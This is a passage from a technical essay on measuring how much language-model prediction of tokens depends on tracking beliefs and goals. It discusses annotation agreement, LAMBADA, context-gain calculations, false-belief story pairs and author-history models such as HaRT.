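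In *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018) let annotators choose several motives for one action. When comparing annotators, the researchers split each count evenly among the chosen categories. This keeps the total correct, but it assumes that every chosen category matters equally.

Dividing points among causes also keeps the total correct and allows causes to count unequally. But annotators can't reliably tell whether a belief supplied 40 or 60 percent of a prediction. If a belief and a goal predict a word only in combination, even the right division is unclear, and formal rules for dividing credit need more information than annotators can give. The best main format is to have annotators choose several categories and mark each cause whose absence would change their best guess. The analyst can collect points for a small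 part of the sample to see how much annotators differ.

### Measuring agreement on a rare label

Raw agreement is the fraction of tokens on which two annotators give the same answer. When a label is rare, this figure will be high even if they seldom agree on where the label belongs, because both leave most tokens unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator used the label just as often but placed it independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

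Suppose that two annotators, A and B, each mark 5 percent of 1,000 tokens as mind-dependent, and that both mark 2 percent.

| | B marks it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks it | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A does not | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Annotators A and B agree on 940 of 1,000 tokens, so their raw agreement, p_o, is 0.94. Each marks 5 percent of the tokens, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. If each had marked half the tokens with the same raw agreement, kappa would be 0.88. If B had marked no tokens, raw agreement would rise to 0.95 and kappa would fall to zero.

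Disagreement between the two annotators has a large effect on the share of loss attributed to tokens that depend on modeling a mind. If all tokens have equal loss, the share is 2 percent if we count only the tokens both annotators marked and 8 percent if we count every token that either marked.

In *Committed Belief Annotation and Tagging*, Diab, Levin and colleagues (2009) had two annotators label the writer's beliefs in a text with 6,188 tokens eligible for a label. The annotators agreed on 95.8 percent of these tokens, but that figure includes tokens neither labeled, so it doesn't show how well they agreed on which tokens express a belief. In the two most common kinds of disagreement, which covered 151 tokens, one annotator used a belief label and the other used none.

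In a study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 91 percent of the time on whether each of 19 detailed motives applied, but Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.24. They note that rare categories raise the percentage and lower alpha, so a low alpha doesn't necessarily mean that annotators were careless. An analyst should publish the full table of counts along with kappa. Sampling in proportion to loss changes how common the label is, so kappa from such a sample isn't comparable with kappa from a uniform sample.

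Better instructions can raise agreement. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008), in *From structure to interpretation*, cite a project by Rubin in which annotators sorted statements into five levels of certainty. Kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.41 with stricter instructions. But some disagreement comes from the text. When Saurí and Pustejovsky examined disagreements in a tenth of their own corpus, about two-thirds were cases of real ambiguity. Making annotators settle on one answer would hide that ambiguity, so it is better to keep both labels and compute the share of loss with each.

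### What existing schemes annotate

Researchers have long annotated beliefs, opinions and motives in text, but usually to record what the text expresses rather than what would help predict its next word. *Finding Common Ground* (Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to telephone conversations, recording what each speaker believes and which beliefs the speakers share. The table compares its scheme with four others.

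| Scheme | What annotators label | Unit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBank, by Saurí and Pustejovsky | How certain each source is that an event happened | Event | Kappa 0.82 |
| Committed belief, by Diab and colleagues | Whether the writer firmly believes a statement | Main word of a statement, often a verb | 95.8% raw |
| Common ground, by Markowska and colleagues | Each speaker's belief and whether it is shared | Event in a conversation | Kappa 0.58 to 0.87, depending on the pair |
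| Story characters, by Rashkin and colleagues | Motives and emotions | One character in one line | 91% raw and alpha 0.24 for detailed motives |
| *MAVEN-Fact* | Whether an event is real, possible or unreal | Event | 96.1% raw |

FactBank is useful because its annotators recorded each source's attitude to a claim separately. In one example, the newspaper Izvestiya says that world leaders pretended everything was fine in Russia's economy. The leaders present the claim that everything was fine as fact, Izvestiya considers it false, and the author reporting this takes no position. Annotators first found the words that introduce sources, then identified the sources, then judged certainty. Their agreement (kappa) on the three tasks was 0.88, 0.95 and 0.82.

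FactBank's scheme would leave most tokens unlabeled if it were used for next-token prediction. Saurí and Pustejovsky's *FactBank 1.0 Corpus documentation* (2009) counts about 9,500 events among more than 77,000 tokens, so roughly seven tokens in eight get no label. In the passage about Clara, an annotator would label "opened" as an event that certainly happened and give "drawer" no label. The annotator would not record her false belief either, because FactBank adds a source only where a word such as "said" or "thinks" introduces one.

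The scheme used by Diab and colleagues is narrower still, since it covers only the writer's beliefs. Annotators label desires, questions and commands "not applicable". They mark all reported speech as something the writer doesn't firmly believe, even if the context makes clear that the writer does.

The MPQA Opinion Corpus covers more mental states. Its annotators mark acts of speech and "private states", which include opinions, beliefs and thoughts. According to Saurí and Pustejovsky, it records whether a passage is subjective or objective, not how certain anyone is. An annotator looking for private states would mark "believed" in "It is widely believed", even though the surrounding words already make that word likely, but would have no reason to mark "drawer".

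Annotating common ground is closer to the problem, because annotators must record what each speaker believes separately. Markowska and colleagues annotated four conversations between close friends or relatives. About 82 percent of the belief labels were "certainly believes", and about 8 percent of the common-ground labels marked a statement that one speaker made and the other rejected. If these conversations are typical, speakers' beliefs mostly coincide, and a predictor would only sometimes need to track them separately.

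The annotation procedure doesn't suit next-token prediction because it requires reading ahead. In one dialogue, a speaker asks whether the other has been "leading the life of Reilly", an idiom for living in comfort, and the other says no. Annotators use that answer to record what the second speaker believed at the time of the question, but a model predicting the words of the question hasn't seen the answer. *Conversational Grounding* (2024) instead labels how each utterance helps build shared understanding and groups utterances into larger units, so its labels are too coarse to distinguish one token from another.

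Rashkin and colleagues' labels come closest to the goal and belief labels, but their procedure encourages annotators to explain actions in hindsight. Annotators saw a line of a story, the lines before it and a character's name, then explained why the character acted that way. For one opening line, an annotator wrote that the narrator wanted company. This may explain the action well even if nothing earlier made it predictable, and the explanation applies to the whole line without indicating which words depend on it. Annotators also recorded emotions that the text never mentions, such as players' fear when their instructor throws a chair. There is no word to label for such an emotion, though it could help predict what the players do next.

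More recent work still labels events. *MAVEN-Fact* used 47 annotators from a commercial company, including eight senior ones who checked 5 percent of the labels. Its 96.1 percent agreement has the same limitation as the figure from Diab and colleagues if most events in the sample were certainly real. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025) gives language models instructions based on FactBank and has them justify a label for each event and source. Its title describes the task as hard for these models, which is a reason to check them against people before using them as annotators. Even if models replaced people, these instructions would still produce labels only for events.

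### Words that people can guess only from the whole passage

*The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) uses people's guesses instead of their explanations. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues wanted words that people can predict from a whole passage but not from its last sentence. They took passages from unpublished novels and removed the final word. They first discarded any passage where at least one of four simple language models gave that word a probability of 0.00175 or more, so each remaining word had a loss of more than 6.3 nats under all four models.

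People did the rest of the selection. One person read the whole passage and guessed the word. If the guess was right, a second person tried. If both were right, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The passage stayed in the dataset only if none of them found the word. About 85 percent of passages failed at the first guess, and only about one in 25 passed every step. The final dataset has 10,022 passages, which cost an average of $1.24 each.

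This shows that people needed the earlier text, but not which part of it they needed. More than 80 percent of the missing words had already appeared in the passage, compared with fewer than 15 percent in the passages that people were asked to judge. Proper nouns made up 48 percent of the missing words. In one conversation among Gabriel, Heather and Flannery, the missing word is the next speaker's name, which a reader can work out largely from whose turn it is. Guessing a random capitalized word from the passage was right 7 percent of the time, more often than any language model that Paperno and colleagues tested in 2016.

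Other words depend on ordinary knowledge of events. Readers can guess that Jack was happy to do all the "driving" because the road is icy, and they can guess "coffee" from a description of breakfast. Some words do seem to involve a mind. In one passage, a woman says that her pregnancy wasn't planned, and the man asks whether she honestly thinks he would want her to have a "miscarriage". Paperno and colleagues point out that a reader has to understand what he infers from her words. But she has also just said that she thought she would lose the baby, which suggests the word even to a reader who doesn't follow his reasoning.

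The filter also removes many words that depend on minds. It would probably reject "drawer" in "Anna came back and looked in the drawer", since at least one of up to thirty guesses from that sentence alone might well be correct. If a simple model had given the word a probability of 1 in 500, the filter would have excluded it even earlier. The filter also excludes all words in the middle of a sentence, and it rejects any word that has a good synonym because people must guess the exact word.

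The main limitation is that people in the last step lose the whole earlier passage, including the names, objects, topic and every sign of what the characters know, so an analyst can't tell from a failed guess which of these mattered. To find out whether "drawer" depends on Clara's belief, the analyst has to change the evidence for that belief and keep the rest of the passage the same.

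## Testing a token by changing its context

An analyst can measure how much Clara's belief helps predict "drawer" by running a model on the passage as written, running it again with the evidence for her belief changed, and comparing the loss on that word. The result depends on how well the edit isolates her belief, because almost any change to a passage shifts some predictions, often for reasons unrelated to belief.

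### Context gain

The context gain of a token is its loss without a piece of context minus its loss with it. The piece can be a single phrase or as much as the author's earlier texts. With w for the token, C for the piece of context and r for the rest of the preceding text,

context gain = log p(w | r, C) − log p(w | r)

A context that doubles a token's probability has a gain of 0.69 nats. If the context makes the token less likely, the gain is negative.

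The measure comes from research on machine translation. Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Translation Require Context?*, wanted to find the words that a system can translate well only if it also has the preceding sentences. Let x be the sentence to translate, C the preceding sentences, y_i the i-th word of the translation and y_<i the words before it. With q for the model's probability, their word-level measure is

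P-CXMI = −log [ q(y_i | y_<i, x) / q(y_i | y_<i, x, C) ]

The name stands for pointwise cross-mutual information. The right-hand side equals the loss without C, −log q(y_i | y_<i, x), minus the loss with C, −log q(y_i | y_<i, x, C), because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms. Fernandes and colleagues note that the measure can apply to any conditional language modeling problem. A language model has no sentence to translate, so x drops out and y_<i becomes the preceding text other than C.

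Both probabilities should come from the same model, because otherwise the gain would also reflect other differences between the two models. Fernandes and colleagues therefore trained a single model on sentences with zero to three preceding sentences, so that it learned to predict both with and without context. Language models get similar training because their data includes both the openings of documents and later parts.

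Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, used the same subtraction on language models to decide which tokens should count for more in training. In one of their examples, from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the character Melquíades returns after about 10,000 tokens without a mention. The loss summed over the tokens of his name is about 5.5 when the model has only the recent text and 3.8 when it has a context long enough to include his earlier appearance, a gain of 1.7. On "inspired", a few words before the name, the longer context raises the loss from 8.49 to 8.75, a gain of −0.26. The large gain on the name shows that the model used text from much earlier in the book, but not that anyone's beliefs or goals helped, because remembering the name would be enough.

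### From high-gain words to categories

Fernandes and colleagues computed the gain for every word in translations of English TED talks into 14 languages, rather than deciding in advance which words need context. They then compared average gains for parts of speech, looked at the words with the highest average gains, and examined the individual occurrences with the highest gains. From these results they drew five categories and wrote an automatic tagger for each. The taggers use word lists, grammar and the alignment between the two languages, so they can label new text without computing any gains.

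Native speakers of eight of the languages checked the tags on 50 randomly chosen utterances, along with every word tagged as ellipsis. The table gives the precision for each category, which is the fraction of words tagged with a category that belonged in that category. The ranges are across languages.

| Category | What the translator needs from earlier text | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical cohesion | The word already in use for the same thing | 0.99 to 1.00 |
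| Formality | How formally the speaker addresses someone, as with French "tu" and "vous" | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Pronoun choice | The gender of a noun in an earlier sentence | 1.00 |
| Verb form | Which of several past tenses fits, for example | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Ellipsis | Words that English leaves out, such as "know" after "I don't" | 0.26 to 0.78 |

The ellipsis tagger did worst in Korean and best in Chinese. It often made mistakes when a translation wasn't literal and the program failed to match the translation's words with the English ones. Precision also doesn't measure how many words a tagger missed.

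An analyst could look for mind-dependent tokens in the same way, by computing gains, reading the highest ones, grouping them and writing rules. The ellipsis result suggests that writing the rules would be hard. Four of the categories have visible signs, such as a pronoun from a short list, but ellipsis depends on something that isn't in the sentence, as a false belief usually does.

Formality is the category closest to a mental one, because the choice between "tu" and "vous" follows a norm about how people address one another. In French, second-person singular pronouns have an average gain of 0.357, compared with 0.021 for all tokens. In Russian, the gains are 0.412 and 0.015. But the tagger marks a pronoun only if the document already contains a word at the same level of formality, so a model could get much of this gain by repeating the earlier form, without estimating the relationship between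 the two people.

Gains between single words are just as hard to interpret. In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) used fill-in-the-blank models to measure how much hiding one word in a sentence changed the probability of another. They linked the words with the strongest effects and compared these links with the grammatical links that linguists had marked. At most about half matched, roughly as many as when each word is linked to its neighbor. A high gain shows that some context mattered, but to find out whether it mattered because of a belief, an analyst needs an edit that changes the belief and little else.

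### False-belief pairs

Psychologists already use this kind of edit in false-belief pairs, which are two versions of a story in which someone moves an object. The versions differ in whether the character who put the object away is there to see it moved. The object ends up in the same place in both, so a predictor that tracks only the object's location should treat both versions the same.

In one of Trott and colleagues' stories, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. Marta moves the wine to the fridge while he is gone. David comes back and wants to put out the wine, and the model has to continue "David thinks the wine is in the". The 192 passages come from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. The versions combine four choices: whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence has "thinks" or "looks for", which place the passage mentions first, and which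 it mentions last. Every passage mentions each place twice. A model that always repeated the first place mentioned, or the most recent one, would be right half the time.

For each passage, Trott and colleagues took the log-probability of the old location minus that of the new one. They counted a model as sensitive if this difference changed reliably with what the character knew, after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 41 open-weight models, 14 were sensitive. They scored an answer as correct if the model favored the old location when the character had missed the move and the new one otherwise. The models averaged 56.4 percent, and the most accurate, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 percent. People scored about 82.7 percent in an earlier experiment with 613 participants, who each completed one passage.

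Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but size alone didn't close the gap. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, most with at least 70 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but none was more accurate than the best 13-billion-parameter model. Their accuracy ranged from 57.8 percent for a version of Mixtral 8x7B to 73.4 percent for a version of Llama 3 70B.

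These accuracy figures can't be converted directly into a share of loss, because accuracy depends only on which of two words is more likely. If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.004 and "fridge" 0.002, its answer counts as correct, but its loss on "garage" is 5.5 nats. An analyst who uses false-belief pairs for attribution has to record the loss on the correct word.

Both versions of a pair should also use the same verb, because "thinks" produces a bias toward the old location. In people, this bias corresponds to odds about 2.8 times as high for that location, and it appeared in all seven of the larger models. If an edit changed the verb along with the belief, part of the gain would come from the verb. It is worth running each pair with both verbs to see whether the result holds.

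### Replacing a belief and removing the evidence for it

A false-belief pair replaces one belief with another, but the evidence definition of dependence concerns how well a predictor would do without information about the belief. That predictor would be uncertain what Clara believes, while a model given the other version of the story has evidence for the wrong answer.

Suppose that, given the rest of the passage, Clara is equally likely to have missed the move or seen it. The model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.8 if she missed it and 0.1 if she saw it. In the actual text, she missed it.

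| Condition | Probability of "drawer" | Loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.80 | 0.22 | |
| Belief replaced | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.08 |
| Evidence removed | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Replacement increases the loss 3.6 times as much as removal does. The gap can be much larger, because the increase from replacement grows without limit as the token's probability in the other version approaches zero. With two equally likely states, removal can never increase the loss by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the average probability is always at least half the probability under the true state.

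The increase in loss from removing the evidence depends on the weights. Characters in stories usually know where their things are, so a reader without the evidence might think it 90 percent likely that Clara knows about the safe. The average is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and removal raises the loss by 1.55 nats instead of 0.58. To choose the weights, the analyst can blank out the evidence, show people the rest of the passage, and ask how likely it is that Clara saw the move. Otherwise, the analyst can report the result for a range of weights.

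It is safer to write both versions, run the model on each, and average the two probabilities with stated weights than to delete the evidence, which looks easier because the model then does the averaging itself. Deleting evidence can have the same effect as replacing it with evidence for the opposite. Without the train journey and "While she was away", Clara and Tom seem to be in the same room, and a reader may assume that she watched him.

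The gain of 0.58 nats also applies only to stories in which Clara acts on her belief. Suppose "safe" is the only alternative, so its probability is 0.2 if she missed the move and 0.9 if she saw it. In a story where she missed the move but opens the safe anyway, evidence of her absence makes "safe" less likely, and the gain is log(0.20/0.55), or −1.01 nats. If the model's probabilities are correct, the average gain over many stories in which she missed the move is 0.8 × 0.58 − 0.2 × 1.01, or 0.26 nats. An analyst who tested only the words that fit a character's belief would report 0.58 nats, more than twice the average.

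Replacement is still useful for detecting dependence, because its larger effect is easier to distinguish from noise. A share of loss should be calculated from the averaged figure.

### The full test

A complete test needs an edit that changes the mental state, a matched control edit that leaves every mental state alone, and several wordings of both. Here is a shorter version of the story about Clara, with a phone call added:

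> Clara put her neighbour's letter in the drawer and took the train to Edinburgh. While she was away, Tom moved the letter to a safe. He phoned to ask her what she had done. When she got back, she went to get the letter and opened the drawer.

The belief edit changes the third sentence to "He phoned to tell her what he had done," so Clara now probably knows that the letter has moved. The control edit changes it to "He wrote to ask her what she had seen." Each edit changes two words and keeps the sentence the same length. Neither mentions the drawer or the safe, so neither gives the model another copy of a word to repeat. If a belief edit had to mention the safe, the control edit would have to mention it too.

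The effect of an edit is the loss on "drawer" after the edit minus the loss before it. Subtracting the control's effect from the belief edit's effect removes the effect of changing the sentence at all. The analyst then repeats the procedure with other names, objects and ways of finding out, because a result from one passage may depend on its particular wording. The probabilities below are invented.

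| Wording | Original | After belief edit | After control edit | Effect of belief edit | Effect of control edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.39 | 0.11 | 1.28 |
| Note on the table | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Seen through a window | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.95 | 0.11 | 1.84 |
| Remark by a neighbor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
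| **Average** | | | | **1.12** | **0.04** | **1.08** |

The average difference is 1.08 nats, but the wordings vary so much that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 2.15. Four wordings are too few here. With 16 wordings and the same spread, the interval would be about 0.72 to 1.43. The neighbor's remark may have produced a weak result because it is too vague for Clara to learn anything from it, in which case the edit failed to change her belief. Annotators can catch such cases before the model is run by reading each version and saying what she believes.

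These are replacement effects. To get the removal effect, the analyst averages the original and edited probabilities in each row, then takes the log of the original probability divided by that average. For the phone call, the average of 0.60 and 0.15 is 0.375, and log(0.60/0.375) is 0.47 nats. Over the four wordings, the removal effect is 0.37 nats. The same calculation for the control edits gives 0.02 nats, which leaves 0.35 nats to attribute to Clara's belief, about a third of the replacement figure.

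Another useful control keeps the belief edit but changes the person in the last sentence. If Tom goes to get the letter, what Clara knows shouldn't matter, because Tom moved it and knows where it is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports this comparison for the passages that Trott and colleagues used. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model failed the test. When the first character had missed the move, the model gave more probability to the old location even for the character who had moved the object. Some of the effect in the ordinary test could therefore come from a general response to somebody in the story being mistaken. A cautious analyst would also subtract the effect for Tom and count only the remainder as tracking Clara's belief.

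### Edits that change too much

A belief edit can change the topic or make the story less plausible. Suppose the analyst has Clara watch Tom lock the letter in the safe. The story may now be about a quarrel, and after "she went to get the letter and", a model might predict that she argues with him instead of opening anything. The loss on "opened" and "drawer" would then rise partly because the topic changed.

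The analyst can check where the lost probability goes. If "drawer" falls from 0.60 to 0.15 and "safe" rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the model's prediction of where Clara will look has changed. If "safe" rises only to 0.12, most of the lost probability has gone to words unrelated to either place, and the edit has probably changed something besides her belief. The analyst can also compare losses on nearby words that shouldn't depend on what she believes, such as "letter". If the loss on those words rises sharply after the belief edit but not after the control edit, the two edits aren't well matched.

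Context length can matter too. In *Exploring Next Token Prediction in Theory of Mind (ToM) Tasks*, Yadav, Shinde and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 insert up to 64 extra sentences into ten short stories about people moving objects. As the stories grew, GPT-2 and Llama 2 generally assigned lower probability to their top guesses. This is a reason to match the length of the control edit, but it is weak evidence about beliefs. Yadav and colleagues defined the "correct" token as the model's own most likely guess, so a fall in its probability doesn't show that the prediction got worse. The added sentences also weren't neutral. In one, a character glances around to make sure that nobody saw him move a letter opener, which gives clues about what he wants and what he thinks others know.

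### Evidence that appears more than once

Writers often give the same information in several ways, so removing one of them may have almost no effect. In the original passage about Clara, the three signs of her absence had a combined gain of 0.69 nats on "drawer". Suppose the probability of "drawer" is 0.60 with all three signs and falls only to 0.58 without the train journey, 0.57 without "While she was away" or 0.59 without "When she got back". The individual gains are then 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02 nats, which add up to 0.10, about a seventh of the combined gain.

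It is therefore better to change all the evidence together first, then restore each piece by itself to see whether it is enough. Dividing the 0.69 nats among overlapping causes is a separate problem.

The annotators' highlighted words are a good starting list of evidence, but people tend to stop looking once they find a sufficient reason. In a long text, some of the evidence may also be far away, since a model can use information from 10,000 tokens earlier, as the Melquíades example shows. If a previous chapter establishes that Tom never tells Clara anything, editing the last page may not change the model's predictions about what she knows. The analyst can shorten the context to a length that people can check, but the result then applies only to predictions from that much text.

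### Models that cannot use the evidence

A gain near zero can mean that the token doesn't depend on a belief, or that the model can't work out the belief from the text. What the character knew had no reliable effect on 27 of the 41 models that Trott and colleagues tested, even though the passages were written to produce one. Before trusting a zero, an analyst should check that the model can follow the scene. *Developmental Trajectories* includes endings that require only facts, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". A model that gets these wrong can't be used to test whether a belief matters.

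Good results on standard stories don't rule out this problem. Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the same examples, such as making the bag of popcorn transparent, and the models failed. These edits take away the character's false belief, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Trott and colleagues cite a 2024 stress test by Shapira, Levy and others as further evidence that small changes break performance.

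In a test of context gain, this failure makes a token look as if it doesn't depend on modeling a mind. If a model predicts "drawer" from the familiar shape of the story, changing the story so that Clara is told about the safe will barely change the loss. Memorizing the text has the same effect. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that GPT-4 matched people on known false-belief tasks that were probably in its training data, and that models don't always perform well on reworded versions. New passages reduce this risk, but only until developers train on them. The passages Trott and colleagues used date from 2023 and are public, so later models may have been trained on them.

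Hu and colleagues suggest that models may fail on transparent-container stories because they don't connect transparency with seeing. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) give some experimental support for this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They changed the stories a step at a time to find out which inference the models were missing, and often it was common sense of this kind. An analyst can do the same when an edit has no effect. If "He phoned to tell her what he had done" leaves the loss on "drawer" unchanged, the analyst can add an explicit statement that Clara now knows the letter has moved. If the loss then rises, the model can use her belief but didn't infer it from the phone call.

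Newer models do better on altered stories, at least when they can reason before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories based on each of Ullman's principles, since the originals might have been in the training data. They found that reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Claude were consistently more robust to changes in the task and the prompt. They attribute the improvement to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new form of reasoning about minds.

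GPT-5 has also done well on other false-belief tasks. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models judged how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. In every condition, GPT-5 gave a likelihood of about 100 percent to the one that matched the character's belief, while the older GPT-4o gave it 43 percent in one condition and about 77 percent in others. On a harder task, where a player must plan actions that lead others to form particular beliefs, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average score was 0.248 higher than people's, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.211 lower. The open models' low scores are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do, and GPT-5 is already more than a year old.

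Still, these results are for answers to questions, not losses on words in running text. When a model computes the probability of "drawer" in a story, it can't write out its reasoning first, so a system that answers perfectly after reasoning may show a smaller gain on "drawer" than its answers suggest. An analyst should run the test on several models that give access to token probabilities, including the strongest available, and report the gain for each. If only the stronger models show a gain, the zeros from the others reflect those models' limits, and the token should keep its mind-dependent label.

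## Testing with the author's other writing

An analyst can change what Clara knows by rewriting two words of a story, but an author's beliefs are harder to edit because evidence for them runs through the whole text and often through other texts too. The analyst can instead give a model earlier texts by the same person and measure how much the loss on a new text falls. This drop is a context gain, with the author's other writing as the added context.

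### Human language modeling

Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, turned this idea into a training task. They object that ordinary training treats two texts by one person as no more closely related than texts by strangers. Their model predicts each token from the earlier tokens and a "user state", a list of numbers that summarizes what the person wrote before. The state changes over time to account for changes in the person's mood.

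HaRT is built from a small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It processes a person's messages in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block it updates the user state, which feeds into an early layer of the network during the next block. The data came from about 100,000 Facebook and Twitter users with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words each. The main test used 2,000 people whose messages were not in the training data.

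For comparison, Soni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on the same messages, without a user state. They report perplexity, whose natural logarithm is the average loss per token in nats.

| Model | Test perplexity | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 116.35 | 4.76 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the messages | 48.51 | 3.88 |
| HaRT | 26.11 | 3.26 |

HaRT's loss is 0.62 nats per token lower than the fine-tuned GPT-2's, a reduction of 16 percent. Another table gives HaRT a perplexity of 27.5 on what the paper describes as the same test set, which would make the difference 0.57 nats. Fine-tuning on social media text had already lowered GPT-2's loss by almost 0.9 nats, so it helped more than adding each person's history.

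Even the 0.62 nats may not come from knowing the person, because GPT-2 was trained on single messages. HaRT's training set had about 17 million messages from 96,000 people, with at most 8,192 tokens per person, so the average message was at most about 46 tokens long. GPT-2 therefore had little context, while HaRT had the other messages in the block as well as the user state. If someone posts five times during a football match, the first four posts help predict the team's name in the fifth, but a stranger's posts about the same match would help too. Perplexity also kept falling as HaRT got more history, up to eight blocks, but more context of any kind could have that effect.

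Soni and colleagues trained a version of HaRT that still processed many messages together but had no user state. They report its scores on two classification tasks but not its perplexity. One task was to decide whether a tweet's author was for, against or neutral toward something, such as legal abortion. HaRT scored 71.1 out of 100 and the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 68.6. When they fine-tuned and tested HaRT without any earlier messages, it still scored 70.8. So most of HaRT's advantage over GPT-2 on this task didn't depend on having the person's earlier messages.

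### The follow-up with a larger model

In March 2026, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues tried the same idea with Llama 3.1 8B in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*. Llama 3.1 8B has about 65 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 version. They put up to 8,192 tokens of one person's texts directly into the model's context instead of using a separate user state. The training texts were blogs, books, reviews and posts by almost 118,000 people.

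They measured only how well the models performed on eight tasks: predicting the star rating for four kinds of review, identifying stance and sentiment in tweets, and estimating an author's occupation and age. They reported no perplexity or loss, so we can't tell from their results whether the 0.62-nat difference shrinks or grows in a larger model.

The task scores show that a larger model doesn't automatically make good use of an author's history. When the researchers left Llama unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, adding the history lowered the scores on all six tasks about single texts. For movie reviews, the score fell from 58.0 to 55.1. The history did help on the other two tasks, predicting the author's occupation and age. After further training on texts grouped by author, the model with history beat the original without it on all eight tasks, though by only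 half a point on movie reviews. A control model trained on the same collection one text at a time scored even higher on stance and sentiment, where most authors had little history. A near-zero gain from an unmodified model is therefore as ambiguous here as in the false-belief tests.

The two studies also differ in more than scale. The 2026 training adjusted only about 0.17 percent of the parameters, and the control model again had less context, with at most 200 tokens per text. Llama 3.1 8B is itself small by current standards.

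Examples from Soni and colleagues (2026) show how an author's earlier writing can help or mislead a model. One tweet criticizes a politician for leaving family planning out of foreign aid. The model without history labeled its author as against atheism, while the model with the author's earlier tweets, which object to religious groups in public schools, correctly chose "for". In another case, a reviewer's earlier complaints led the model to predict one star for a review that gave four. In a third, the author's history contains the same two sentences as the tweet being tested, so a language model could predict them by copying, without modeling what the author believes.

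### Author vectors

An earlier comparison avoids the difference in context length. Delasalles, Lamprier and Denoyer (2019), in *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models*, trained an older type of neural network on 45,000 titles of machine learning papers and, separately, on 40,000 New York Times headlines. One version kept the usual start marker, and the other replaced it with a vector, or list of numbers, learned for each author. Otherwise, both versions had only the title or headline so far as context.

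| Test | Perplexity without author | Perplexity with author | Gain (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper titles, same years as training | 53.8 | 48.0 | 0.11 |
| Paper titles, later years | 80.7 | 77.2 | 0.04 |
| Headlines, same years as training | 112.4 | 100.1 | 0.12 |
| Headlines, later years | 114.5 | 113.1 | 0.01 |

The gain from knowing the author nearly disappears for later headlines, probably because the vectors mainly captured what each reporter was covering at the time. Delasalles and colleagues found that the vectors for computer vision researchers and language researchers formed separate clusters. Their full model lets an author's vector change over time, and the reporters whose vectors moved most had switched subjects, for example from New York news to the arts and then to world news.

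The full model's gains were larger, at 0.14 nats on titles and 0.15 on headlines from the same years. But it also used the publication year, which the version without authors lacked, so some of the gain may come from trends across the field, such as the rise of deep learning. These gains can't be compared directly with HaRT's because the networks and texts are so different.

### Why the gain is not a bound

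An author's earlier texts contain beliefs and goals, but also favorite topics, dialect, stock phrases and the names of relatives, any of which can lower the loss on a new text. Research on personalization, which adapts a model's answers to a particular user, has the same problem at the level of single tokens. In *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compute the context gain of the user's information for each token. They note that the tokens that matter most in writing tasks tend to be stylistic, as with a user who starts every piece with "No joke". The gain, which they describe as a causal effect, is the effect of adding text to the prompt, and in their writing tasks that text increased the average prompt from 96 tokens to 1,364.

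*SteerX* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same calculation. It takes one of a user's texts, gives the model all the others, and labels the tokens with the largest gains "preference-driven". One version labels a fixed percentage of tokens this way, even if the user's preferences affect none of them. The theory compares the user with a reference user who has no individual preferences, but the calculation uses an empty history instead, so the name of a user's home town could easily count as preference-driven.

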